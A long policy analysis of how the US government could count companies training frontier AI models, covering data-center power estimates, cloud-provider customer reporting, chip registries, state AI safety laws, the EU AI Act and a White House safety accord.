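Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that five sites would probably pass one gigawatt of total power during 2026. Multiplying its later estimates of IT power by the usual PUE (the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power) gives totals that can be compared with that forecast.

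| Site | Forecast date for 1 gigawatt | Later estimate of total power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 gigawatts in March |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.3 gigawatts in June |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 0.8 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | below 0.7 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Oracle and OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | 1.15 gigawatts by November |

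Two of the five were still short of a gigawatt near the end of the year, and at least two of the others seem to have reached it months late. Forecasts based on images and permits are better than press releases, but these forecasts were still too optimistic overall. A careful count of planned clusters should allow for several months of delay.

Estimates for existing data centers also change. In June, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus as the largest site as of late May, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Prometheus is not in the top five of its latest ranking, where the fifth-largest site has 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed that many chips, so Epoch AI has presumably revised its estimate downward.

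### Why requests for grid connections overstate plans

A developer must ask a utility for a connection before a large data center can draw power from the grid. These requests come early and state a size in megawatts, but adding them up would greatly overstate the capacity that developers plan to build.

A developer has good reason to apply to several utilities if it doesn't know which can supply power first. If it wants one 300-megawatt data center and applies in Ohio, Virginia and Texas, the requests add up to 900 megawatts, but it will build at most 300. Some applicants are property developers who hope a promised connection will attract a tenant, and they may never find one. Neither kind of request necessarily identifies the company that would use the chips.

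*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that special tariffs for large customers and other measures to weed out speculative projects are being developed. Charges or deposits make it more expensive to file spare applications for power, so the total requested should become more realistic where utilities adopt them.

A registry of large power users would help more with counting. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, proposed one in July (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Energy Department wants PJM to be able to track whether each project enters service "or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Such tracking could remove duplicates within PJM's territory, but it wouldn't show whether a project listed in Ohio was also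 listed in Texas.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets, has since approved a proposal under which utilities must report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load registry. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the standard applies within PJM. The 50-megawatt cutoff happens to be close to BIS's cluster threshold, which works out to between 51 and 59 megawatts of total power for Blackwell chips. The cutoff is too high for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which would reach BIS's threshold at about 14 megawatts, based on their 8-bit speed.

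### What the images cannot show

A count of companies depends largely on contracts and on equipment inside the buildings, which overhead images don't show. The tenant is often secret. In June, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, three times the capacity of Colossus 2 today, but it did not name the chips' owner or user. QTS rents data centers to other companies, so the hardware there may be held by a company already in the count or a new one.

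Images also don't show which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers them from what the owner was buying at the time, allowing three months for installation. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold 69,000 H100s, or 48,000 Blackwell chips equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, so a wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a typical error in estimating power.

For some companies, the estimates of data center capacity and total chips aren't independent. Epoch AI derived SpaceX's chip holdings from its analysis of SpaceX's data centers, so agreement between the two wouldn't confirm either. Epoch AI avoids using such figures circularly, but someone combining its databases could easily do so by accident.

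Satellite images also don't show whether a data center is training models or serving customers. Thermal images might show whether a hall is running, and SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. But the heat looks the same for both uses.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst may be able to estimate the number of rows of racks from a data center's foundations before the roof goes on. Satellites have to photograph the site during those months, under clear skies, because the roof will then hide the foundations.

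### A federal survey of electricity, not of models

The federal government has begun asking data centers about energy, but only in voluntary pilots. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, launched three in March 2026, covering Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. The agency's head said the first questions included whether a site had backup power and what fuel it used, Kearney reported for Reuters.

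In a reply released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Energy Information Administration (EIA) said it planned a mandatory national survey. On November 27, it proposed an annual form for every American data center designed for at least one megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents, plans to start in 2027 and will accept comments until January 26. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer. Each response would take about 8.7 hours, far less than BIS's proposed reports.

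Congress may add another source. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would make the agency include computing sites in Form 861, one of its existing surveys.

Even the government's own estimates of data center energy use still depend on private data. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used data from three market research firms. One was Omdia, whose estimates Epoch AI also used to work out who buys Nvidia's chips, so an error in Omdia's data could affect both analyses.

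The new survey's one-megawatt threshold would cover nearly any site with a reportable cluster, including the small Rubin installations that satellite analysts overlook. But electricity use alone wouldn't distinguish an AI cluster from a bank's servers. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the AI policy group ARI, proposes a mandatory framework that would also separate the electricity used for training from that used for inference. This would be far more useful for identifying developers, though a cloud company might have to ask its tenants for the breakdown.

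BIS probably couldn't use the responses as a mailing list. EIA would collect them under a 2018 confidentiality law that generally limits such data to statistical purposes, and would publish only totals.

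## Reports from cloud providers and chip sellers about their customers

The owner of a rented data center knows who its tenants are and how many chips each has reserved and for how long, because it has to bill them. A government could ask the companies that rent out or sell AI chips to name every customer that gets enough of them to train a large model. Even a developer that discloses nothing publicly has to sign a contract with one of these suppliers before it can start training, so their reports could also reveal companies that are only planning a model.

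### The January 2024 proposal for foreign customers

The Commerce Department proposed a duty of this kind on January 29, 2024, three days after BIS sent out its survey of developers. It would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (remote access to servers, storage and networking). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, the proposal would have required each provider both to run a program for identifying its foreign customers and to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking.

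President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign account holders in January 2021 (Arnold & Porter, 2024), and President Biden added the training reports in Executive Order 14110. A provider had to report a transaction when it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn (2024) noted that knowledge included awareness that a transaction was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from willful blindness. A cloud company that rented 50,000 chips to a foreign AI laboratory without asking any questions probably could not have claimed that it lacked knowledge.

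The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. When President Trump revoked the Biden order, he removed the instruction behind the training reports but left his own 2021 order in place.

### What a version for American customers would need

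The proposal would have added almost nothing to BIS's count because it left out American customers. Providers would have tracked every customer's identity but verified only those of foreign customers, according to Crowell & Moring (2024). A domestic version would have to require providers to verify and report American customers as well.

Requiring reports about US customers would also need a different legal basis. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the training reports relied on the president's emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. They consider the Defense Production Act too weak for permanent checks and expect that Congress would have to legislate. The Act might be enough for a bare list of large customers, though, since it lets the president demand reports from "any person".

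The government has since added stricter rules for foreign customers. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since November 19, narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centers and exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

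The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's export-control measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the cutoff is about 760 H100s. A data center in Malaysia therefore has to find out whether a tenant with 1,000 H100s has a Chinese parent company, but no federal rule requires a cloud company in Virginia to tell anyone that an American start-up has rented 100,000.

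The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Those reports would not cover an American start-up that is just training a model, because that is not misuse.

### Know-your-customer checks

The most detailed plan for such checks comes from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed it from banks, which have to verify who their clients are and report suspicious activity. It would work roughly like this:

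1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first near the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly.
2. Each cloud company converts a customer's chip-hours into operations and keeps a running total, with warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects and verifies its registration, tax number, directors and ultimate owners. It also asks what the computing is for and whether the customer is subletting any of it.
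4. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the check, the provider cuts off its access.
5. The provider reports customers that match a government list of high-risk signs, such as unclear funding or ties to a country of concern.

With a threshold of 10^26 operations and 40 percent utilization, the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million H100-hours. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, so the provider would normally know about them in advance.

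The last step limits the plan's usefulness for a count. An ordinary American developer might match none of the high-risk signs, in which case the provider would keep its name on file but not report it. One sign, a request for far more computing than today's leading models need, would catch a few developers. A count would require providers to name every customer above the threshold.

The running total also overstates the size of a customer's models. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as training it, because of experiments and repeated attempts. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may have trained no model with more than 2.5 × 10^25.

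### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to examine what data cloud companies already record. Most of that data comes from billing and maintenance.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, and how they are linked | Yes, from the order | Whether the customer could train a large model |
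| Hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most operations the customer could have performed |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Yes, it meters this | Whether machines elsewhere are taking part |
| Traffic between servers | Usually | Which machines are working on the same job |
| Power draw | Usually | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps at what |
| Activity inside each chip | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
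| Code and training data | No, by design | What the model is |

A provider that knows only how many chips a customer used and for how long can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation, which Heim and colleagues call the compute budget. They estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but about 38,000 would be enough at that utilization if each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. A provider that screened only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some that could pass the threshold in 90 days.

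To find out how a customer uses its computing power, the provider has to classify the work. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular bursts of traffic between servers and little traffic to or from the internet. A cluster that serves a model to the public exchanges data with users all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

### How well the signals separate training from other work

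Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers had run themselves. Several studies from 2026 test the harder task of telling whether a chip is training a model or running one.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It works largely because training includes a step that adjusts the model's parameters, which inference does not. The speed of the chip's memory limits that step, so the power draw dips briefly.

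A cloud company could detect training without a probe on every cable. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from inference and other work using readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, without slowing the chips down. Deliberate disguise makes training harder to detect with either approach, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

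These results are encouraging, but they come from small tests. Gargiulo and Kulp's largest model had 21 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster of 50,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers a whole data center measured by one meter, but it uses simulated power data.

Even a small error rate matters when most customers are not training large models. Suppose a cloud company has 200 customers with big clusters, ten of them are training large models, and its classifier is wrong about 3 percent of customers. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about six others. Taking readings over weeks instead of seconds should remove random errors, but not errors caused by unusual work. The company could also ask customers what they are doing and check the answers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026)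 tests this idea on recordings of declared inference with stretches of training hidden in it.

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem, because the model generates attempts at tasks as part of training, and generating them is also inference. A provider that logged this step as inference might report a run as just below 10^26 operations when it had exceeded that threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two converge. For a count of companies, it would be safer to report chips and hours, and to use the training or inference label only to decide which companies to question.

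### One project at three cloud companies

Developers often rent from several providers, partly because no single one has enough free chips. An imaginary start-up, Dunlin AI, trains a model in three stages on H100s at 40 percent utilization. It rents some of the computing time under its own contract, some under a subsidiary's contract, and the rest from a reseller called Marram.

| Provider | Customer on the contract | H100s | Days | Operations |
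|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dunlin AI | 13,000 | 100 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| B | Dunlin Research LLC | 11,000 | 100 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| C | Marram | 10,000 | 100 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The project takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the federal threshold, but each provider handles less than half of 10^26. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, no provider would reach the 50 percent warning, so Dunlin would not appear in the count. If providers instead had to name every customer above 10^25 operations, the government would receive three names and might count three companies.

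To arrive at one, somebody has to combine the ownership records that link the subsidiary to Dunlin with Marram's record of its customer. They also need the chip types, quantities and dates, in the same units, to add up the operations. The total would show that Dunlin used enough computing to train a model above the threshold, but Dunlin could equally have trained three smaller models. The data traffic offers a clue, because a single large model would have to move from one provider to the next before it was finished. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up only about two terabytes. That is an unremarkable transfer for a customer this size, so officials would probably have to ask Dunlin what it trained.

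Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of use as well as the total. In the example, each of Dunlin's three clusters would reach 10^26 operations in 223 to 289 days if left running. A rule based on rate, covering any customer able to reach that total within a year, would therefore have flagged each of the three contracts on the day it began.

They also argue that splitting a project this way would be impractical, because a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. That argument holds for a run of 10^27 operations but not for Dunlin, which is just above the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations also suggests that a company no longer needs a tenfold increase to stay near the frontier.

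Providers could look for shared customers themselves. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would match "Dunlin AI" with "Marram" only if every provider recorded the same identifier for the ultimate owner. Antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can tell one another. It would be simpler for each provider to report to the Commerce Department and let officials do the matching.

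### Developers that own their machines

If cloud companies had to report their customers, their reports would identify OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, and other customers such as Reflection AI. Such reports would also be the best way to find a start-up with no product on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence, if it rents its chips. But Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX do much of their work on their own machines, where the provider and the customer are the same company.

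Heim and colleagues want internal use to be treated like a sale. They also suggest inspections and whistleblower protection, because a company reporting its own use would in effect be checking itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters built into the chips, which could make the company's figures more trustworthy. This gap has little effect on the count of companies, since the five are already on every list.

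### Sales records and a chip registry

Chip sellers could help count the companies that hold the hardware, but the immediate buyer in their records is often a server manufacturer, and the buyer may not be the user. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a case abroad in which Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Chip sales records would list Megaspeed but not any such customers.

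Heim and colleagues support a chip registry in which companies must report both sales and later transfers of the most advanced chips. Suppose two American cloud companies each buy 30,000 H100s through server manufacturers, and one later sells all its chips to the other. Nvidia's invoices would list the manufacturers as the buyers. A list of first owners would show two companies with 30,000 chips each, both below the 50,500 that BIS's proposed threshold implies at 8-bit precision. Only a registry updated at every resale would show that one company now holds all 60,000.

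The registry could also identify the owners of the quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity that Epoch AI's estimates from public accounts leave under "Other". Up to 20 unidentified American owners of large clusters may be in that category. The registry would also have to record where each chip is, or the government could not distinguish a cluster from the same number of chips in six cities. It would list legal owners, including companies like AI XPV Platform that exist only to hold title, so the government would need the cloud companies' reports to learn who was using the chips.

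### Location checks on exported chips

Congress has shown more interest in chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, to catch smuggling to China. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself. The act is one of three chip-security bills that may go into the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

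A server at a known place can check a chip's location by contacting it and timing the reply. Data travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. That can rule out a distant country, but it can't tell one building in Ohio from another. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could implement them.

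The Chip Security Act would do little to help count US companies. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one. It would not cover a chip that Nvidia sells in Texas and the buyer resells in Ohio.

It could help indirectly, by improving the figure that analysts subtract from total sales. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Any uncertainty in that number makes the number left for unidentified American owners less certain too. BIS's November rule also helps a little, by requiring exporters to report advanced chips they send to American-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's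 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government will therefore learn about some American hardware that a domestic registry would miss.

### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and business abroad

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and some services technically prevent the provider from seeing their data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only what the customer ordered and was billed for, which the provider already knows. That answers most of the privacy objection if providers have to report only chips, hours and ownership. The answer is weaker if they also have to classify the work, because detailed readings from a chip can reveal something about the model running on it.

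Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, because a rental record comes close to revealing the training compute that developers keep secret. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each know what Anthropic rents from them, but all three develop competing models, and none should learn what Anthropic rents from the other two. This is another reason for the government to combine the reports.

American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, which suggests that reporting on customers could be expensive. But banks have to check millions of ordinary customers, whereas only a few cloud customers spend tens of millions of dollars on a single project, and the provider has probably looked into their finances already. The banks' experience also suggests that a reporting duty achieves little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that banks largely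 ignored theirs from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

Customers might also move to foreign cloud companies that report nothing. Both papers treat this as a serious risk and recommend common international rules, with access to American chips as leverage. The risk that American developers will move seems modest while chips are scarce and so many of the largest clusters are in the United States. A developer that moved its training to a Norwegian cloud company would no longer appear in American providers' reports, but it would still be a US company, so a reporting duty on the developer itself, like the one BIS proposed, would still apply.

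## Laws and agreements that select companies by revenue or by name

A company that trains models only on its own machines has no cloud provider to report it, so a complete count also needs a legal duty on developers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that places duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, though most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois will also require these larger companies to register and will publish a list of them. The registration duties begin on January 1, 2027, and no American agency appears to have published an official count before then.

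### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up controlled by a company with revenue above that threshold is therefore "large" even if it has no revenue of its own, but a minority investor's revenue normally doesn't count.

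The law covers a company from the first day of its training run. BIS's proposal covered planned runs too, so BIS would have learned of the same run three to six months earlier. A company that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer under the law indefinitely, whereas BIS's proposal would have let it stop reporting after seven quarters without new activity.

If a company downloads an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it a little, the result is a frontier model, because the law adds later training to the original run. But the company is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

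The two tiers have different duties:

| Provision | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
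| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Neither tier has to register, and the law doesn't require any agency to keep a list. California's Office of Emergency Services could make a partial list, since large developers send it confidential summaries. The public can't get those summaries through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but with the information anonymized and combined.

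Counting the frameworks on companies' websites would give too high a number if companies below the threshold publish them too. The Legislature found that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The facts a developer must publish when it releases a model include the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but not its training compute, so a reader can't tell from them whether the law required the publication.

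Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, is more favorable. It describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years. The objection seems right about coverage, though, because a company that wrongly decides it is below 10^26 operations makes no claims for the government to verify.

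California's *SB 53* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can determine its status before it starts training, and whether outsiders can verify that status. Outsiders can verify revenue fairly easily because listed companies publish it, but training compute is hard to verify, as repeated errors in outside estimates have shown.

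### New York's register

Under the original version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier model needed both more than 10^26 operations of training and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the two thresholds were close. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs about $97 million and would have fallen outside the law. As computing became cheaper, the dollar threshold would have excluded more and more models that met the operations threshold.

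According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the spending test with California's two tiers in nearly the same words. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is a weak restriction for a product sold over the internet. It also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, whereas BIS would have counted them.

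The important difference for a count is the register. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's costs. The statement has to include:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
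- its main address and any offices in New York
- its significant owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the company must list only owners of at least 50 percent.

An office within the state's Department of Financial Services must then publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The law firm Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed" after the legislation passed. This is registration rather than licensing, because the section gives the office no grounds for rejecting a company that files and pays.

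A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, a small amount for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Separately, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to submit a required document. Registered companies also have a reason to help with enforcement, because they split the office's costs and each new registrant should reduce the others' shares.

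Companies have to renew their statements every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. If a company stops working on frontier models without telling the office, its name could stay on the list for almost two years. The law doesn't set a deadline for publishing the first list, so companies may have to start filing before the public has a count of them.

### Illinois's register and audits

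Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its filing duty is nearly identical to New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires large frontier developers to file with the state's emergency management agency from January 1, 2027, and requires the agency to publish a list. Companies must renew every year, so the list should be somewhat more current than New York's.

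Two independent lists can be checked against each other. If a company that sells the same model nationwide appears on only one, either it has missed a filing or it has an unusual reason for thinking that one law doesn't apply. But the lists aren't independent where both laws depend on the same private calculation, so a company that underestimates its training compute will be missing from both.

Illinois requires annual independent audits, unlike California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. California's bill required audits starting in 2030 until legislators removed the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California State Assembly. An auditor could help correct the list by finding that a company misreported its revenue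 or training compute. But only companies that already consider themselves covered will hire an auditor, so the audits won't find companies missing from the list.

The definitions also differ slightly. The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defined a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It didn't explicitly require that person to have used all of the computing power. Under that wording, a company that fine-tunes a very large open model could more plausibly be a frontier developer than in California, though it would need $500 million in revenue to be on the list.

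All three states leave room for federal rules to replace some of their own. In New York, a developer that follows an approved federal standard for reporting incidents satisfies only the incident-reporting part of the law, so it would still have to register. Illinois lets a developer comply with "this Act" to the extent that it meets a federal standard. A company might argue that this excuses it from filing, although the argument would be weak if the federal standard had no register. Congress could also override the state laws altogether. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that a federal law doing so is a stated goal of the US government. If that law had no register of its own, the country would lose its only official lists of these companies just as they were starting.

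### How many names to expect

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. The estimate is plausible, but the article's explanation isn't. It says that 10^26 operations is several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no current model meets the threshold. If that were true, the law would cover only companies that had already begun a much larger run. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, and xAI's Grok-3 had probably passed it that February.

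Outside evidence suggests that five American companies have trained models using more than 10^26 operations: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. All five have far more than $500 million in revenue, so all should register if those estimates are right. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also have enough revenue, but they must register only if they have trained or started training a model above the computing threshold. Nvidia's best-known recent model appears to be far below it. The list should therefore include at least five American companies and probably no more than eight.

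The total could be higher because the laws don't require a developer to be American. A large Chinese or French company that offered a frontier model in New York would have to register there. Subsidiaries could also add names, because revenue is combined across a corporate group but each developer must file, and one group might include two developers. Officials could use the ownership information to merge these entries and to recognize more easily that an older xAI model and a new SpaceX model come from the same group.

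Most start-ups will not be on the list, at least at first. Quillback, the imaginary company that would have notified BIS in April 2025, started its training run that September. If it begins selling the model in March 2026 and takes in $600 million by the end of the year, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2027, sixteen months after the run began. If it took in only $400 million, it would stay off the list until at least January 2028, even if its model were among the most capable in the country.

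California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California State Assembly describes the increase to $500 million as one of several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The lower threshold would have covered growing start-ups a little earlier, but it would still have excluded start-ups with no sales.

The revenue test makes it more practical to lower the compute threshold. If a state lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, start-ups that crossed it would stay in the lower tier until their revenue passed $500 million. The companies added to the published lists would be ones such as Amazon or Microsoft, if their largest runs fell between the old and new thresholds. Nvidia would probably still not be listed.

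### Notification in the European Union

American developers may already have told the European Commission more than they have to tell the US government. The European Union's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 operations of cumulative training compute, or after the provider learns that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025 and covers American companies that put models on the European market.

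The Act has no revenue test at this step, so a start-up that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission on the same terms as Google. A company that intends to keep its model to itself is probably not a provider for these purposes, so a laboratory without a product might still not appear among the companies that notify.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, for instance because of its abilities or its number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that, as an exception, it doesn't pose the risks the Act covers. The American state laws have no equivalent of either step. The power to designate models below the threshold would help regulators cover very capable models that took little compute to train.

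The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^25.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category, while protecting trade secrets. To get BIS's number of developers from this list, someone would have to group the models by company and remove the foreign companies. The list would also omit American companies that don't sell in Europe and include models too weak to meet the American definition.

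### Six signatures at the White House

A federal agreement covers six specific companies. On September 29, 2026, they and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Reuters named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters also reported that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

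The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the pact's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Counting the signatories doesn't require anyone to estimate training compute or convert chip counts, but the number depends on whom the White House invited and who agreed to sign. Five of the six are the companies that outside evidence puts above 10^26 operations. This overlap is weak confirmation, because officials choosing well-known developers would have looked at the same public information. The sixth, Nvidia, is the least certain of the eight probable developers and may have been included because of its chips.

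Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both train large models and own more AI chips than most of the companies that did. In separate agreements from May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests them before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the center's predecessor in August 2024.

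Together, these agreements and the accord include seven companies, counting xAI as SpaceX. These are all of the eight probable developers except Amazon. No single agreement includes all seven, so someone who relied on one would find five or six and might not realize that a company was missing.

Lists of signatories are also poor evidence of which companies plan to develop models. Before a young company has a model, it has little reason to promise board oversight, and the White House has little reason to invite it. None of the five American start-ups and labs that have raised large sums to build their own models appears in either set of agreements.

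### A federal review with secret thresholds

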